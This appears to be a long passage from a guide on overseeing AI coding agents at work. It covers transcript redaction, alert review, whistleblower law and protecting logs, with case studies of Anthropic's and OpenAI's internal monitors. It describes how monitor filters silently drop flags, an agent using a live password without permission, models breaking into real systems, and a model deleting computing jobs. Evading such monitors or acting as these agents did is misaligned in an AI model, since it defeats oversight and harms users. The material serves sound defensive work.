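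Someone also has to choose how long a key lasts. Xia and Park use a new key for each session, which makes it harder to link one person's sessions. That suits Ines, who judges one alert at a time. An investigator comparing three months of sessions needs the codes to match across them, so the software should recode those sessions with a single key when the case opens. Using a new key for each case means that two investigators on different cases cannot combine their files to profile the same employee.

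A *summary by a model* is the easiest to read but the hardest to check. The agent's own summary to Marta was accurate but omitted the one fact that mattered. A separate model might do better, but text in the transcript can steer what it writes, and readers cannot tell from the summary what was left out. Summaries are useful for choosing which transcripts to open, but they are a poor basis for dismissing an alert or accusing an employee.

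### How often automatic redaction fails

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of redaction tools. The researchers generated texts about 100 invented people with realistic American demographics, ran the texts through redaction tools, and had a language model guess who each text was about. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five Americans were likely to share them.

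| Redaction tool | Details stated plainly | Details written in unusual ways | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Microsoft's Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure left the fewest people identifiable, partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text that an investigator might have needed. Presidio did much worse outside English. For plainly stated details, the share of people identified rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, so a company with staff in several countries should test its redaction tool in each language.

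Another tool rewrites a text repeatedly until a model can no longer guess the details. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact list of 15 kinds of detail to hide, identification of plainly stated details fell to 2%. When they gave it only five of the 15, 44% remained identifiable. The shop should therefore write its own list, including order numbers and delivery notes, rather than rely on a supplier's default. The researchers chose texts because the people in them were easy to identify, and they used models that are no longer current.

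Newer models can also search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and had web pages. They removed the people's names and asked AI agents to identify them. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% correctly. Wen and Li then masked the remaining names, such as those of places and companies, in a sample of interviews whose subjects agents had identified. At least one agent still identified 85.3% of these subjects. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, but it would make transcripts unsuitable as evidence.

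The 85.3% applies to people who were already identifiable and easy to find online. Wen and Li also searched for the people behind 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, and found verified matches for 43 (3.4%). The true figure may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic can check the rest. But colleagues don't need the web to identify an employee, because they know who is on the refund project, who was away on Tuesday and who ends every request with "cheers".

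Passwords and keys are a separate problem because a single miss can be enough to cause harm. Xia and Park planted 852 of them in artificial transcripts. Typed labels left 23.5% exposed, mainly because a key can appear in pieces or inside a longer string. Their full system, which also tracks such fragments, leaked none. By the formula in the previous section, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.35%, but only for the kinds of secret that Xia and Park planted.

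Small miss rates add up over a long transcript. If a tool hides 98% of names and its misses are independent, the chance that it hides all forty customers' names is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. The shop can avoid this by redacting text according to where it came from. The software can identify which tool call queried the customer table and hide the whole result without recognising any names. The shop should use a recognition tool only for text of mixed origin, such as Marta's messages or the agent's reasoning.

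An agent or insider could also use redaction to conceal stolen data by disguising it as a long password, which the software would then hide from Ines. The extract should therefore always state how long each hidden item was and where the agent sent it. A 9,000-character "password" sent to an outside address, for example, is reason to open a case.

### The cost of having no good redaction

Without redaction they trust, people usually leave sensitive sessions out of monitoring. For this reason, some Anthropic employees who handled user data had opted out of the AI supervisor for coding sessions by February 2026.

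They had a good reason, since users had not agreed to let a researcher read their data in a flagged transcript. But as a result, the supervisor did not read some of the sessions in which an agent could do users the most harm. Although it had caught 91% in a test on 187 artificial sessions with subtle attacks, it could not catch any attacks in those unread sessions. People still reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, but this would not catch an agent that read or copied user data without changing any code.

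Staged disclosure can avoid this choice. The agent has already read the user data, so having a second model read it in the same closed system adds little exposure, provided the system keeps no extra copy. Most of the new risk comes from what leaves the system, so a flag that contains only a category, a score and a coded extract could go to a reviewer with much less risk to users. If even the extract is too sensitive, the team allowed to handle the data can supply the reviewer, as long as nobody reviews their own sessions. Some contracts forbid any second use of customer data, even by software. In that case, the company can still run fixed rules on tool names, row counts and destinations, which don't require the data itself.

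### How American intelligence agencies reveal names

US intelligence agencies have used reversible redaction on a large scale for years, with published figures on its use. When a report on foreign intelligence mentions an American, the agency often masks the name, for example as "U.S. person 1". An official who needs the name must request it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets minimum rules for these requests in *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports*.

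The agency has to record who is asking, which report the request concerns, and the name or title of every person who will receive the identity. For each recipient, it also needs a reason, based on facts, why that person's duties require the name. A manager therefore cannot get a name for a whole team by explaining why one member needs it. Only the head of the agency, or someone to whom the head has delegated the power in writing, may approve a request. If the information came from another agency, that agency must agree too. The agency keeps the records for at least five years, including who approved or refused. (Urgent requests follow a faster route, with the full reasons due within five business days.)

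An extra rule applies between a presidential election and the inauguration. If a request is known or believed to concern a member of the incoming president's transition team, the agency's top lawyer must also agree, and the agency must notify the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees within 14 days. The outgoing government might otherwise use intelligence reports to watch its successors. A second approver is also worth the trouble in similar situations at a company, such as when a manager asks for the name of an employee who recently complained about that manager.

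The table gives the number of requests, from ODNI's *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the office's annual statistics on surveillance.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (one agency missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Share denied in full | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Agencies approved about 94% of the requests they received in 2025. The paperwork may discourage people from asking without a good reason, or approvers may approve almost any request. The totals fit both explanations, and only someone who reads a sample of approved requests can tell which is more likely. One reason to read a sample is that the share of refusals fell while requests rose by a third.

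The number of requests is also an imperfect measure of how many names are revealed, because one request can cover many names. The National Security Agency (NSA) revealed 24,487 identities in 2025 from reports based on one major surveillance programme, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. An organisation that counts only requests would also overlook names that reports give openly, since nobody has to request those. The number of NSA reports from that programme that openly named at least one "U.S. person", a term that includes some companies, rose from 1,243 in 2023 to 2,000 in 2025, while the total hardly changed. There can be good reasons to print a name, but a count of requests would not include these cases.

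The shop's own version can fit on half a page, with the case number, the code to reveal, each recipient and the reason for including them, the approver, and the date. The shop should count the requests, the identities it reveals, and the extracts in which redaction missed a name.

### Keeping the subject of a case from reading it

FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how he searched the bureau's case system for his name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to see whether anyone suspected him.

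In the spring of 1999, he discovered that the FBI was searching for a Russian mole. He was the mole, but the investigators were pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Within a day he had that officer's name, and he decided to warn the Russians about the investigation. The FBI had not meant to put the case in the system, but employees had uploaded many of the documents by mistake. Sensitive files had restrictions, but headquarters staff could easily override them.

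The system could also record who searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only if someone had alleged wrongdoing. Hanssen ran thousands of searches unnoticed. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, he would have struggled to explain the searches he ran on himself, and reviewing the records would have identified him as someone to investigate. He told his questioners that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Two years after his arrest, the agents in charge of a case still received no immediate notice when someone tried to open it without permission.

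With staged disclosure, a search for "Marta" in the shop's case files finds nothing, because the files contain only codes. The software should also block Marta, and every agent running on her behalf, from any case about EMPLOYEE-7. It should give her the same answer whether or not such a case exists, since "access denied" would reveal that it does. Hanssen asked colleagues to run searches for him on one occasion, so the software should notify the investigator when anyone not working on the case tries to open it. Many people look themselves up out of curiosity, so one search is no evidence of guilt, but it is harder to explain why someone searched for their own name, their agent's account and the configuration file from the incident on the same evening.

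Investigators also have to keep their notes out of places that agents read. A coding agent with access to the company chat could find a discussion of its own case there and repeat it to the user under investigation.

### Legal limits on monitoring staff

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to transcripts that contain information about employees or customers. Employers may monitor only with a lawful reason, and employees' consent rarely counts as one, because people cannot freely refuse their employer. Most companies rely instead on a legitimate interest, such as security, which they must weigh against the employees' rights. They must also tell staff about the monitoring, collect no more than its purpose requires, and delete the records when they no longer need them. Before monitoring staff systematically, they will usually also have to assess the risks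 to those staff in writing. National laws can add conditions, and in some countries the employer must first reach an agreement with employee representatives.

A transcript recorded for security may not automatically be used for other purposes, so a manager may not search the archive to find out who has asked an agent about resigning. Marta's question about sick leave gets even stricter protection because the GDPR puts health in a special category. Privacy law also still applies when codes replace names, because the GDPR treats text without direct identifiers as pseudonymous, as Krčo and colleagues explain.

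The UK has kept similar rules since it left the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office, its data protection regulator, advises employers to choose the least intrusive monitoring that meets their purpose and to tell workers what they monitor and why. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances. To judge whether text is anonymous, the regulator considers whether a motivated intruder, an outsider who tries hard to identify someone, could succeed. According to Krčo and colleagues, its recent guidance requires companies to consider intruders who use language models. Given Wen and Li's results, few detailed transcripts are likely to pass this test.

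Employees can also ask for a copy of the data their employer holds about them, which may include notes on a case. Legal exceptions can protect an investigation, but they differ between countries. Someone outside the case should get legal advice and decide which exception applies before the first request arrives.

### Narrow access and wider reading

Privacy is a strong reason to keep the number of readers small. The forty customers cannot object to what a reviewer reads about them. Staff who believe colleagues read their sessions may move awkward questions, and some of their work, to a private account that the shop cannot monitor. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research in which keeping records for accountability raised worries about surveillance and met with resistance.

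On the other hand, people who read more widely notice things that reviewers limited to extracts would miss. A detector mostly finds what someone thought to look for, and an extract mostly shows what the detector found. Anthropic says its employees routinely report surprising or worrying behaviour by its models, especially in the first days with a new one. They notice it during ordinary use, when they can see the full session. Wider reading also makes it harder for a single reviewer to hide something.

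Transcripts differ greatly in what they contain, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. Anyone can read the prompts and logs of GitHub's cloud agents on public repositories, so Richards and colleagues could collect hundreds of thousands of them without asking the developers. The shop could let all its engineers read sessions that used only test data, once the software has removed passwords and private messages. Sessions that reached the customer database would go through the four stages.

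Several software detectors can scan the full text of those sessions inside the closed system. A few people should still read some of the sessions without redaction, because an extract doesn't show what it leaves out. Two readers could read ten randomly chosen sessions a month, after the shop has replaced any live passwords in them. The customers in those sessions lose a little privacy, and the shop should tell them so in its privacy notice.

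## Reviewing flags and dismissing alerts

Ines, the shop's reviewer, is looking at the coded extract of Marta's session. She can dismiss the alert with one click or open a case that will take someone several days. Dismissing it is tempting when she is busy, so the procedure for closing alerts should make a dismissal take some work too.

### From flag to closure

The detector proposes a *severity*, a rating of how much harm the flagged action could do on its worst plausible reading. The severity determines how soon a person must review the flag, what evidence is needed to dismiss it and who may do so. The time limits below are a judgement about what would suit a small company.

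| Severity | Example | A person looks within | Evidence needed to dismiss | Who may dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent edits a file outside its project folder | Five working days | The extract | One reviewer, or software under an approved rule |
| Moderate | The agent uses a password nobody gave it | One working day | The extract and one record from outside the session | One reviewer |
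| High | The agent sends customer data to an unknown address | One hour | The extract and two records from outside the session | Two reviewers |
| Critical | The agent switches off logging or edits its own record | Fifteen minutes | A completed case | The investigator and the head of the organisation |

An organization with nobody on duty at night can have the software pause the agent until someone reviews the alert. Any reviewer may raise an alert's severity alone, but lowering it requires a second person, because an alert downgraded from high to low needs less evidence to dismiss and can wait a week.

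The software assigns each alert to one named reviewer. If reviewers pick from a shared queue, they can leave the hard alerts for each other or take one about a friend. Without a named reviewer, it may also be impossible to find out later whether anyone looked at an alert. In the follow-up letter about the models that had broken into real computer systems, Casar asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

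If the time limit passes, the software reassigns the alert to another reviewer and notifies the manager. It must never close the alert. Some ticket systems close anything untouched for thirty days, which would filter out alerts under a rule that no one approved.

To dismiss an alert, the reviewer picks a reason from a short list and attaches what that reason requires.

| Reason | What the reviewer is claiming | What the reviewer attaches |
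|---|---|---|
| Mistaken flag | The flagged action did not happen | The lines of the transcript that show this |
| Authorised | It happened, and someone entitled to allow it had done so | A record of the permission, dated before the session |
| Harmless | It happened without permission but did no damage | A list of the data and systems it touched |
| Duplicate | Another open alert covers the same action | The number of that alert |
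| Test | A colleague staged it | Confirmation from whoever ran the test |

Many tools offer only "false positive" as a reason for dismissal, which doesn't distinguish between the first three. Femi uses these reasons to tune the detectors, so if Ines marks a real but harmless login as a false positive, Femi will teach the detector to ignore such logins. Similarly, the flawed training environments stayed in use after Anthropic's reviewers dismissed them as false positives, because nobody fixes a problem recorded as a detector error.

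Ines can't dismiss the alert on Marta's session as "authorised", even though Marta has access to the customer database. That reason requires a record, made before the session, that someone had allowed the agent to use the live password, and there is no such record. Marta writes that she would have said yes if the agent had asked. That may well be true, but she didn't give permission beforehand, and she couldn't have if somebody else is responsible for the customer data. Ines can't use "harmless" either until someone has checked where the forty rows went, so she opens a case.

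### Who may not close an alert

Marta may not close the alert herself, even if she is on the reviewing rota that week. Ines should ask her to explain what happened, but her explanation goes into the file as evidence.

The team whose deadline depends on the alert is not allowed to close it either. Suppose the refund fix has to go live on Friday and the software has paused the agent until someone decides on the alert. Everyone on the refund project gains from a quick dismissal, including people who have never seen the session. Most of them would be honest, but with the deadline so close, they would find a weak explanation more convincing than they would have on Monday.

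Anyone named in the alert is also excluded from reviewing it, including people whose part is easy to miss, such as the colleague who left the live password in the configuration file. If that colleague was Ines, the alert is partly about her own mistake.

The assignment software can enforce most of this. It has the real names, so it can look up who started the agent, who belongs to the project, and which staff names and accounts appear in the full transcript. It will exclude too many people, because it counts even an innocent mention in an email list as a match. In an organization of five people it may exclude everyone, and the extract then has to go to the reviewer at another company.

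The software should let reviewers dismiss alerts only one at a time. A reviewer who dismisses 200 alerts together is judging a category of action, which is the same kind of decision as changing a filter. The software should send anyone who wants to dismiss a category to Femi and Greta, who handle changes to filters.

### Second readers and reopened alerts

Two people read every high-severity alert before it closes. The second reader sees the extract without the first reader's decision, since people who know a colleague's answer tend to find reasons to agree with it. If the two readers disagree, the alert becomes a case.

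A second reader should also see a random share of the other dismissals. If Ines handles 200 alerts a week, of which ten are high-severity, a 5% sample of the rest adds about ten more, so the second reader has twenty a week. By the formula used for suppressed flags, 300 such dismissals without a mistake would limit the share of wrong ones to about 1%, though at ten a week that takes thirty weeks. (It also assumes that second readers notice mistakes, which planted flags can measure.)

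Anyone allowed to read a dismissed alert may reopen it without approval by writing one sentence of explanation. The software assigns it to a reviewer who has not handled it before and keeps the original note unchanged. It should also reopen alerts automatically in a few situations, such as when a new alert involves the same password or outside address, or when a permission attached as evidence turns out to be false. Reviewing an alert that was reopened by mistake takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to make reopening hard.

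Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows why an inquiry's findings have to stay open to correction. The company had found three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, when it noticed that the search had missed a set from environments with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, seven months old, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it only because they had kept the transcripts and were looking through them for another purpose.

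### How one trader talked his way past 74 alerts

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion through the hidden bets of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. He bet on the direction of share prices and entered fake trades that appeared to cancel the risk. Before anyone was due to confirm a fake trade with the other party, he deleted it and, if necessary, entered another. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, counts 947 fake trades of this type.

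The inspectors also went through the emails of the departments that were supposed to check on traders, and found 74 alerts about Kerviel's transactions. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. Some of the anomalies were obviously odd, such as a trade due to mature on a Saturday.

The inspectors found few cases in which the control staff had broken a procedure. The problem was the procedures themselves. Staff were responsible for clearing discrepancies between two computer systems, and Kerviel could always clear one for them by cancelling or correcting a trade. For one group of alerts after another, the inspectors noted that nobody had taken the initiative to check whether his explanation was true or to tell a superior, and that the procedures had not explicitly required either.

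Kerviel also varied his invented trades, so that different departments noticed different anomalies and few people had to deal with him repeatedly. He backed up his answers with forged emails seven times. Some confirmations that looked independent also came from him. When control staff asked an assistant in a separate division about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about his trading, including purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The department handling the letter tried to verify Kerviel's explanations by sending them to his manager, who did not react.

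The last alert took twelve days to resolve. On 7 January 2008, a risk report showed an enormous exposure to one trading partner, from eight of Kerviel's invented trades. An employee asked him about it the next day, and he replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late". She later admitted that she had not understood his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the report, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

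It came back because another department was calculating how much capital the bank needed, using data extracted on 8 January, before Kerviel had cancelled anything. On 16 January an accountant there wrote that the values were "hyper significant" and asked for an investigation. He later called his email an excess of zeal, because another team had already verified the trades, but that team had relied on documents Kerviel had forged. On 18 January senior staff questioned Kerviel, found his answers unclear and received another forged email. On Saturday 19 January somebody telephoned the supposed trading partner, which ended the fraud.

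The bank was investigating itself and had an interest in showing that a clever liar had deceived its managers. The count of 74 alerts was also made in hindsight, by inspectors who knew the culprit and could pick his alerts out of everything else the departments handled. An employee who saw one or two of them had no particular reason to suspect fraud. Still, a phone call exposed Kerviel, and the staff could have made that call after any of the 39 alerts directly linked to his invented trades.

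At the shop, the person under review must not supply the only evidence for closing an alert. The severity table therefore requires records from outside the session, and Ines has to obtain each one herself from a source that person doesn't control. If Marta forwards an email showing she had permission, it does not count, but Ines can look up the permission in the ticket system or call the person responsible for the customer data, using the number in the staff directory. The rule also covers the agent's own account, including its summary and any notes it left in the code.

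An anomaly still needs an explanation after it is gone. If Marta's agent deletes its copy of the forty rows after Ines asks about them, the login still happened, and the deletion also needs explaining.

Ines should also be able to see that an alert is the seventh about the same person in three months. The codes in her extracts change with every session, so she can't count the alerts herself, but the software can print the count on the extract without showing who the person is. After the third alert, the software could raise the severity of each new one by a level.

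If Ines has forty moderate alerts a week and spends ten minutes finding an outside record for each, the searches take most of a working day. The software can save her much of that time by attaching the relevant ticket and the database's own log to the extract before she opens it.

### How software makes most dismissals

In a large organisation, software dismisses nearly everything before it reaches a reviewer like Ines. Anthropic has published enough about its internal monitoring to show this step by step.

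In February, the AI supervisor for coding sessions ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and produced about 10,000 positives a week. For most employees, it checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that agents made. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filtered out the common kinds of false alarm. A tool running on the same model summarized the remaining transcripts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the supervisor on several sets of artificial attacks but had not tested the filter.

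By April, Anthropic had a new arrangement with two monitors, and researchers were reading about 50 sessions a week. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company disclosed that the second stage, a filter, removed 95% of the flags from one of these monitors. A summarising tool then picked out the most worrying of the rest, which in effect dismissed the others, and about 30 summaries a week from that monitor reached a researcher. If 10,000 flags went in during a week, the filter would leave 500, and the summarising tool would set aside another 470 that nobody had judged to be harmless.

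There is little evidence on what this software wrongly discards. Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged misconduct into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four. That result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The company did not run this test for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without checking whether they had begun to discard more real problems.

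Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more catastrophic misconduct. The company said it would have liked to see both incidents. The pipeline did report several of the most serious things the model had done, and some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

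Suppose that 20 of 10,000 flags in a week are real problems, the filter passes four in five of these to a reviewer, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in ten of those. The filter loses four real problems and the reviewer loses one or two. Someone who wanted to hide a particular kind of conduct would do far better to add a line to the filter's instructions than to bribe the reviewer, because the line would work every week. Whoever controls the filter therefore has the most power to dismiss flags, and an organisation that restricts its reviewers carefully but lets any engineer edit the filter leaves that power unprotected.

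According to ai.rud.is, the August report still put the number of sessions read each week at about 50. If that number stays the same now that Anthropic has extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, the software will have to dismiss a larger share, even if nobody decides that it should. U.S. Bank got into trouble in much the same way, by limiting the number of alerts to match its number of investigators.

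In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic; the remainder came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigned a category and severity to suspicious ones. People then reviewed the serious cases. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

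OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the number Anthropic's researchers read. The similarity may be a coincidence, as the two companies count different things, but it suggests how much a specialised team can review. Fewer than one in ten thousand of OpenAI's tens of millions of sessions produced a moderate alert. A model assigned the severity, so its line between low and moderate determines what the team reviews, as Anthropic's filter does.

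According to OpenAI, the monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, so it is not a hard test. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

Its escalated cases go to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. A security team is used to looking for intrusions and a safety team for bad behaviour by the model itself, so they are likely to notice different things in the same transcript. If both receive every case, neither can close one without the other knowing, and an alert about one team's manager can go to the other team. An organisation copying this should check that the two managers report to different people.

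### What an AI tool may close alone

Security departments have long used software to sort alerts, and language models now let it read the evidence as well as match patterns. The best argument for letting such a tool close alerts is the volume of material to read. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the four known incidents again. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 working years to read them.

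Unlike human reviewers, a model also doesn't become less careful over a day of reviewing alerts. When software closes an alert, no colleague has to read the transcript, which protects the privacy of staff and customers. OpenAI gives this as a reason for showing people only the sessions that look problematic.

The opposing argument is that hardly anyone knows how often these tools are wrong. The published figures come only from Anthropic's test with five transcripts and a few similar exercises, and finding four known incidents again does not show how many unknown ones a search missed. An AI tool may also share the blind spots of the monitor whose flags it sorts, or be misled by the same text in a transcript.

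A fair compromise is to let the tool close low-severity alerts under rules that Greta has approved, giving the same reasons and evidence as a person would. It can freely raise an alert's severity but never lower it. For alerts of moderate severity or above, it can collect the outside records and draft a note, but a person decides. The tool needs a separate identity from the monitor so that the log shows which of them took each action. Changing the tool's instructions or model counts as changing a filter.

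The second reader should draw separate random samples of the tool's dismissals and Ines's. If the tool closes 95% of the alerts, a mixed sample would contain few of hers. A wrong dismissal by the tool also deserves a wider response than one by a person, because the tool has probably made the same mistake on every similar alert. Femi should search for those alerts and reopen them.

It also helps to record which alerts nobody reviewed. When a tool ranks 500 alerts and a person reads the top 30, the other 470 should stay in the system as "not reviewed". If the system marks them "dismissed", a manager will see an empty queue and may conclude that the team has enough people.

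### Alerts about executives and monitoring managers

The procedure so far depends on Ines being able to open a case about anyone. She may hesitate if EMPLOYEE-7 turns out to be the head of the company or the manager who writes her appraisal.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, examines the most extreme version of this problem, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The safeguards it proposes include monitoring AI systems for suspicious behaviour, auditing models for secret loyalties, and security against insiders who tamper with training. A leader who wants to do something seriously wrong usually needs help from many employees, some of whom may refuse or talk, but an AI agent may do neither. Monitoring then provides part of the check that reluctant employees used to provide, and it can't do that if the leader can close the alerts.

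Most alerts about executives will be far more ordinary, such as an agent opening the payroll file while preparing a board presentation, but the same route works for them. The software checks the staff directory and never assigns an alert to someone who reports, directly or indirectly, to the person it concerns. Alerts about executives, or about anyone who manages or administers the monitoring, go outside the normal queue to two recipients at once. At a large company, these could be the board member who chairs the audit committee and an outside law firm. There are two because an executive may be on good terms with either one.

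The people on this route must not be able to change it. Otherwise, Ines's manager could return the alert to the ordinary queue by editing the list of executives or briefly changing who reports to whom in the directory. One of the two outside recipients must therefore approve any change to the list, and the software notifies both when the directory changes for anyone on the list.

Executives will point out that their sessions contain merger plans and salary talks that a reviewer shouldn't read. That is a good reason to give their alerts to outside counsel, but not to exempt their agents from logging. Outside counsel will know less about the company and take longer, but they can use codes when they question the investigator, as the shop's personnel manager does, so that the investigator doesn't learn whom the case concerns.

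Reviewers also need this route for disagreements. If a manager tells Ines to close an alert that she thinks is serious, she should be able to send it to the outside recipients without asking permission. The shop has no audit committee, and only the owner is above its managers. If an alert is about the owner, an outside accountant or lawyer can keep a copy and give advice, but only a regulator or a court can overrule the owner, however the company divides powers internally.

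The law offers reviewers at some companies a further protection. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), these developers may not punish a covered employee for disclosing certain dangers, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. The employee may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the belief doesn't have to be correct.

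The law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Someone who reviews alerts about a developer's own agents seems to fit, though an engineer who comes across a flagged transcript by chance might not. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026), a guide for lawyers, recommends that trained staff monitor it. Who those staff answer to matters a great deal when a report is about an executive.

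According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the events on the law's list include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. A reviewer whose manager dismissed an alert about such deception would have a strong case for going to the attorney general.

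Most wrongly dismissed alerts, such as one about forty customers' refund records, fall well short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), the law defines this as a risk that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Older California rules, which SB 53 extends, separately protect reports of ordinary law-breaking, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But both sets of rules are in the state's labour code and protect only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A reviewer in London or Bangalore who reads the same company's alerts would have to rely on local law, so the company should promise all its reviewers the same protection in writing.

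## Protecting logs and investigation records from deletion

In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, downloaded gigabytes of his employer's confidential data. To hide this, he changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make colleagues appear responsible, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. Slashdot quotes court documents that mention "one-day lifecycle retention policies" on certain Amazon Web Services (AWS) logs. *Ubiquiti breach*, an entry by the security firm Wiz, places the setting on the storage used by CloudTrail, which logs what people and programs do in an AWS account.

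Ubiquiti then put Sharp on the team investigating the theft, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. While on the team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. An internet outage at his home had interrupted the service that masked his IP address while he was copying code, and a log recorded the real one. Investigators also had records showing that he bought the masking service five months before the theft, and he could not shorten the retention period for those records. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and in May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

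Sharp didn't need to delete the logs himself, because the storage system would delete them automatically a day later. Anyone who can change retention settings can therefore delete logs, though a list of permissions may show this only as "edit storage settings". At Marta's shop, only Oskar may delete transcripts, but if Femi can edit the retention period, she can delete them too.

NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information, including log settings, and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. Seven optional enhancements add stronger protections, such as separate storage and dual authorisation. According to Open Security Architecture's listing, NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes separate storage, but none of the baselines includes dual authorisation. An organisation can therefore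 follow NIST's baselines and still let one person delete its logs. The U.S. Department of Education has chosen to go further, and its *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) adds both dual authorisation and read-only access.

### Copies the operators cannot reach

The outside copy recommended earlier for small teams is also the most useful protection for large ones. The recorder should send each record to that copy as soon as the record exists. If it sends records only at midnight, somebody who acts at noon has twelve hours to delete the evidence.

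A recent case suggests that there may be little time to protect logs after an employee is dismissed. In an indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that two brothers deleted databases and event logs after a government contractor dismissed them on 18 February 2025, and later reinstalled the operating systems on their company laptops. They allegedly asked an AI tool for database commands they didn't know. If the allegation is true, a lack of technical knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle to destroying logs.

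The recorder needs permission to add records to the outside account, but not to read, overwrite or delete them. An attacker who takes over the recorder could then fill the account with junk, but the earlier records would survive. NIST treats reading, writing, appending and deleting as actions that an organisation can permit separately. It also suggests keeping the copy on a different operating system from the original, so that one software flaw does not expose both.

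The outside account will contain everything the shop's agents have seen, which makes it worth attacking. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) credits Google with recognising that logs are an attack surface and need their own security. The shop can encrypt the records before sending them and withhold the key from the outside firm. But destroying the key would make the records unreadable, so it needs the same protection from deletion as the records.

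AWS provides one such copy by default. Customers can view the last 90 days of administrative actions in their account, but they cannot delete entries. Shortening a retention period is an administrative action, so the change would appear in this list even if the customer's own log were gone. The list does not include reads of individual files, so it cannot replace a full log.

### Append-only storage and who can override it

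*Append-only storage* accepts new records but does not allow anyone to change or remove old ones. Products differ in whom this restriction covers. The Object Lock feature in Amazon's S3 storage service has two retention modes, which protect each version of a file until a set date, and a separate hold with no end date. Splunk, a widely used program for searching logs, limits deletion to a separate role.

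| Setting | What it prevents | Who can still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Deleting or overwriting a locked version before its date | Anyone with a special bypass permission who asks to use it |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | The same, and also shortening the period or changing the mode | Nobody inside the account, including its owner login; closing the whole account removes the files |
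| S3 legal hold | Deleting a version for as long as the hold is on | Anyone with permission to remove holds |
| Splunk's "can_delete" role | Deleting search results by anyone without the role, including ordinary administrators | An administrator who assigns the role to themselves |

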